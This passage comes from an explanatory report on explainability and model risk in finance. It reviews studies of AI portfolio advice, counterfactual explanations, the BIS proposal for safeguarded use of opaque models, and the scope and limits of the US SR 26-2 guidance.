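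The advice changed how much risk people took. Participants with the aggressive recommendation ended up with 1.2 percentage points more expected return and 2.1 points more volatility than the others, but their Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk, did not detectably differ. Since each portfolio came with its own sensible-sounding justification, a client couldn't use the justification to decide which one to choose. The recommendations were also unstable. Choi and colleagues asked each model 100 times and used its most common answer, which GPT-4o gave only 16 times.

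After the task, 27% of participants believed that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommended one, but this was true for only 3%. A direct comparison of the two portfolios might have helped these people more than a paragraph about the recommended one.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested other forms of explanation on house prices. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have led to a different result. An interval counterfactual gives a range of values instead of a single one. For example, a pension adviser might write, "We would have suggested fewer shares if you were retiring in two to five years." Only the interval version significantly improved both understanding of the model and demonstrated trust in it among participants, though greater trust benefits a client only if the advice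 is good.

Clients may also give too much weight to recent results. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), people's trust in an automated adviser barely changed when they were told it had passed a certification or a mathematical check. Their trust changed much more when they learned that an investment had succeeded or failed, although one outcome is very weak evidence of skill.

### Less explainable models under safeguards

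Bank supervisors have to decide how much explanation to require before a bank may use a model. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, points out that most existing guidelines never mention explainability. They imply it through other requirements, for example that directors understand a model's limits and that independent validators assess whether its design is sound.

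Most of the weaknesses they list in current explanation techniques also appear in the studies of market models. Explanations can be unfaithful, unstable, or plausible but misleading, and there is no agreed standard for checking them. An explanation may also fail to hold for a wider population.

They therefore advise banks to combine several techniques when a model is complex. For important decisions, supervisors could require either a readable model or sufficiently informative explanations of an opaque one. A developer who chooses a complex model might also have to show how much better it performs than a simpler one.

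Their boldest proposal would let banks use some models that fall short of the explanation standard. The model would have to perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones, the shortfall would have to be limited, and the decision would depend on how risky the use is. The bank would have to test the model's stability often, monitor its outputs and strengthen human oversight. Automatic circuit breakers could halt the model in extreme conditions, and for high-impact uses the bank would have to be ready to withdraw it quickly. When banks use such models to calculate the capital they must hold against losses, supervisors could limit the models to certain kinds of risk or set a stricter minimum on the result.

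This approach is reasonable for a model that clearly predicts better, but few of the market forecasting models discussed so far do. For Chinese shares, for example, the boosted trees were barely more accurate than logistic regression. A validator who applied the performance condition strictly would often approve the simpler model.

Human oversight may also be a weaker safeguard than it seems. The apartment experiments and the study of fraud analysts suggest that people often fail to correct a model's errors, whether or not they are given an explanation. Circuit breakers and limits on a model's use don't depend on a trader noticing a problem.

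According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, developers, validators and supervisors mainly need to know how a model behaves overall, while a customer wants to know what determined one decision. For customers, they suggest counterfactuals, such as telling an applicant that the bank would have approved the mortgage if their debt had been 15% lower. Like a customer, a trader with one forecast needs that case explained, but the trader must also judge how reliable the model is.

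### What the US guidance asks for

On 17 April 2026, three US agencies replaced SR 11-7, the guidance that banks had used since 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the new version, SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't binding, and they write that a bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

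SR 26-2 covers traditional statistical models and AI models that are neither generative nor agentic (able to carry out tasks on their own). It would therefore cover a bank's neural volatility forecaster but not a language model that writes about the forecasts. If a bank used the stock-narrative system, the guidance would apply to the boosted trees but not to the text that clients read. The agencies leave the controls for excluded systems to each bank's risk management.

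The agencies mention interpretability only once, in the part of the guidance on whether a model's design is sound. Where a theoretical assessment is impractical, they suggest "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". They don't define these measures or express a preference between readable models and post-hoc explanations. Because of the "or", a validator may compare an opaque network with HAR and the naive forecast without explaining the network. The guidance does treat complexity as a source of risk, which gives banks a mild reason to choose simpler models.

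Testing and monitoring receive much more attention. Developers may test a model on data and periods not used to train it, compare different methods and examine the quality of the inputs. The bank normally validates the model before first use, and specialists with enough independence and authority to force changes should challenge it. Once the model is in use, the bank compares forecasts with outcomes and watches for changes in market conditions. If performance deteriorates, it may adjust or rebuild the model. The same principles apply to a model from an outside supplier, even if the supplier keeps the code secret.

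This emphasis suits market forecasters, since only out-of-sample results can show that a model has skill. A validator would still benefit from examining explanations, although the guidance doesn't require it.

The agencies give traders less specific guidance. They ask users to understand a model's limitations and to supplement its output with other information, but they don't say what should accompany an individual forecast. Under the old guidance, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, business users were supposed to be able to question a model's assumptions when its output didn't make sense. Traders can do that only if the bank gives them the assumptions in a form they can use.

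The guidance does the least for clients because it concerns risks to the bank. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had already noted that existing model-risk guidelines didn't explicitly cover a firm's responsibilities to its customers. They want firms to tell people when they are dealing with AI, explain in simple terms how it contributed to a decision, and give them a way to complain and seek redress. SR 26-2 contains none of these duties, so clients have to rely on other laws or the bank's own policies.
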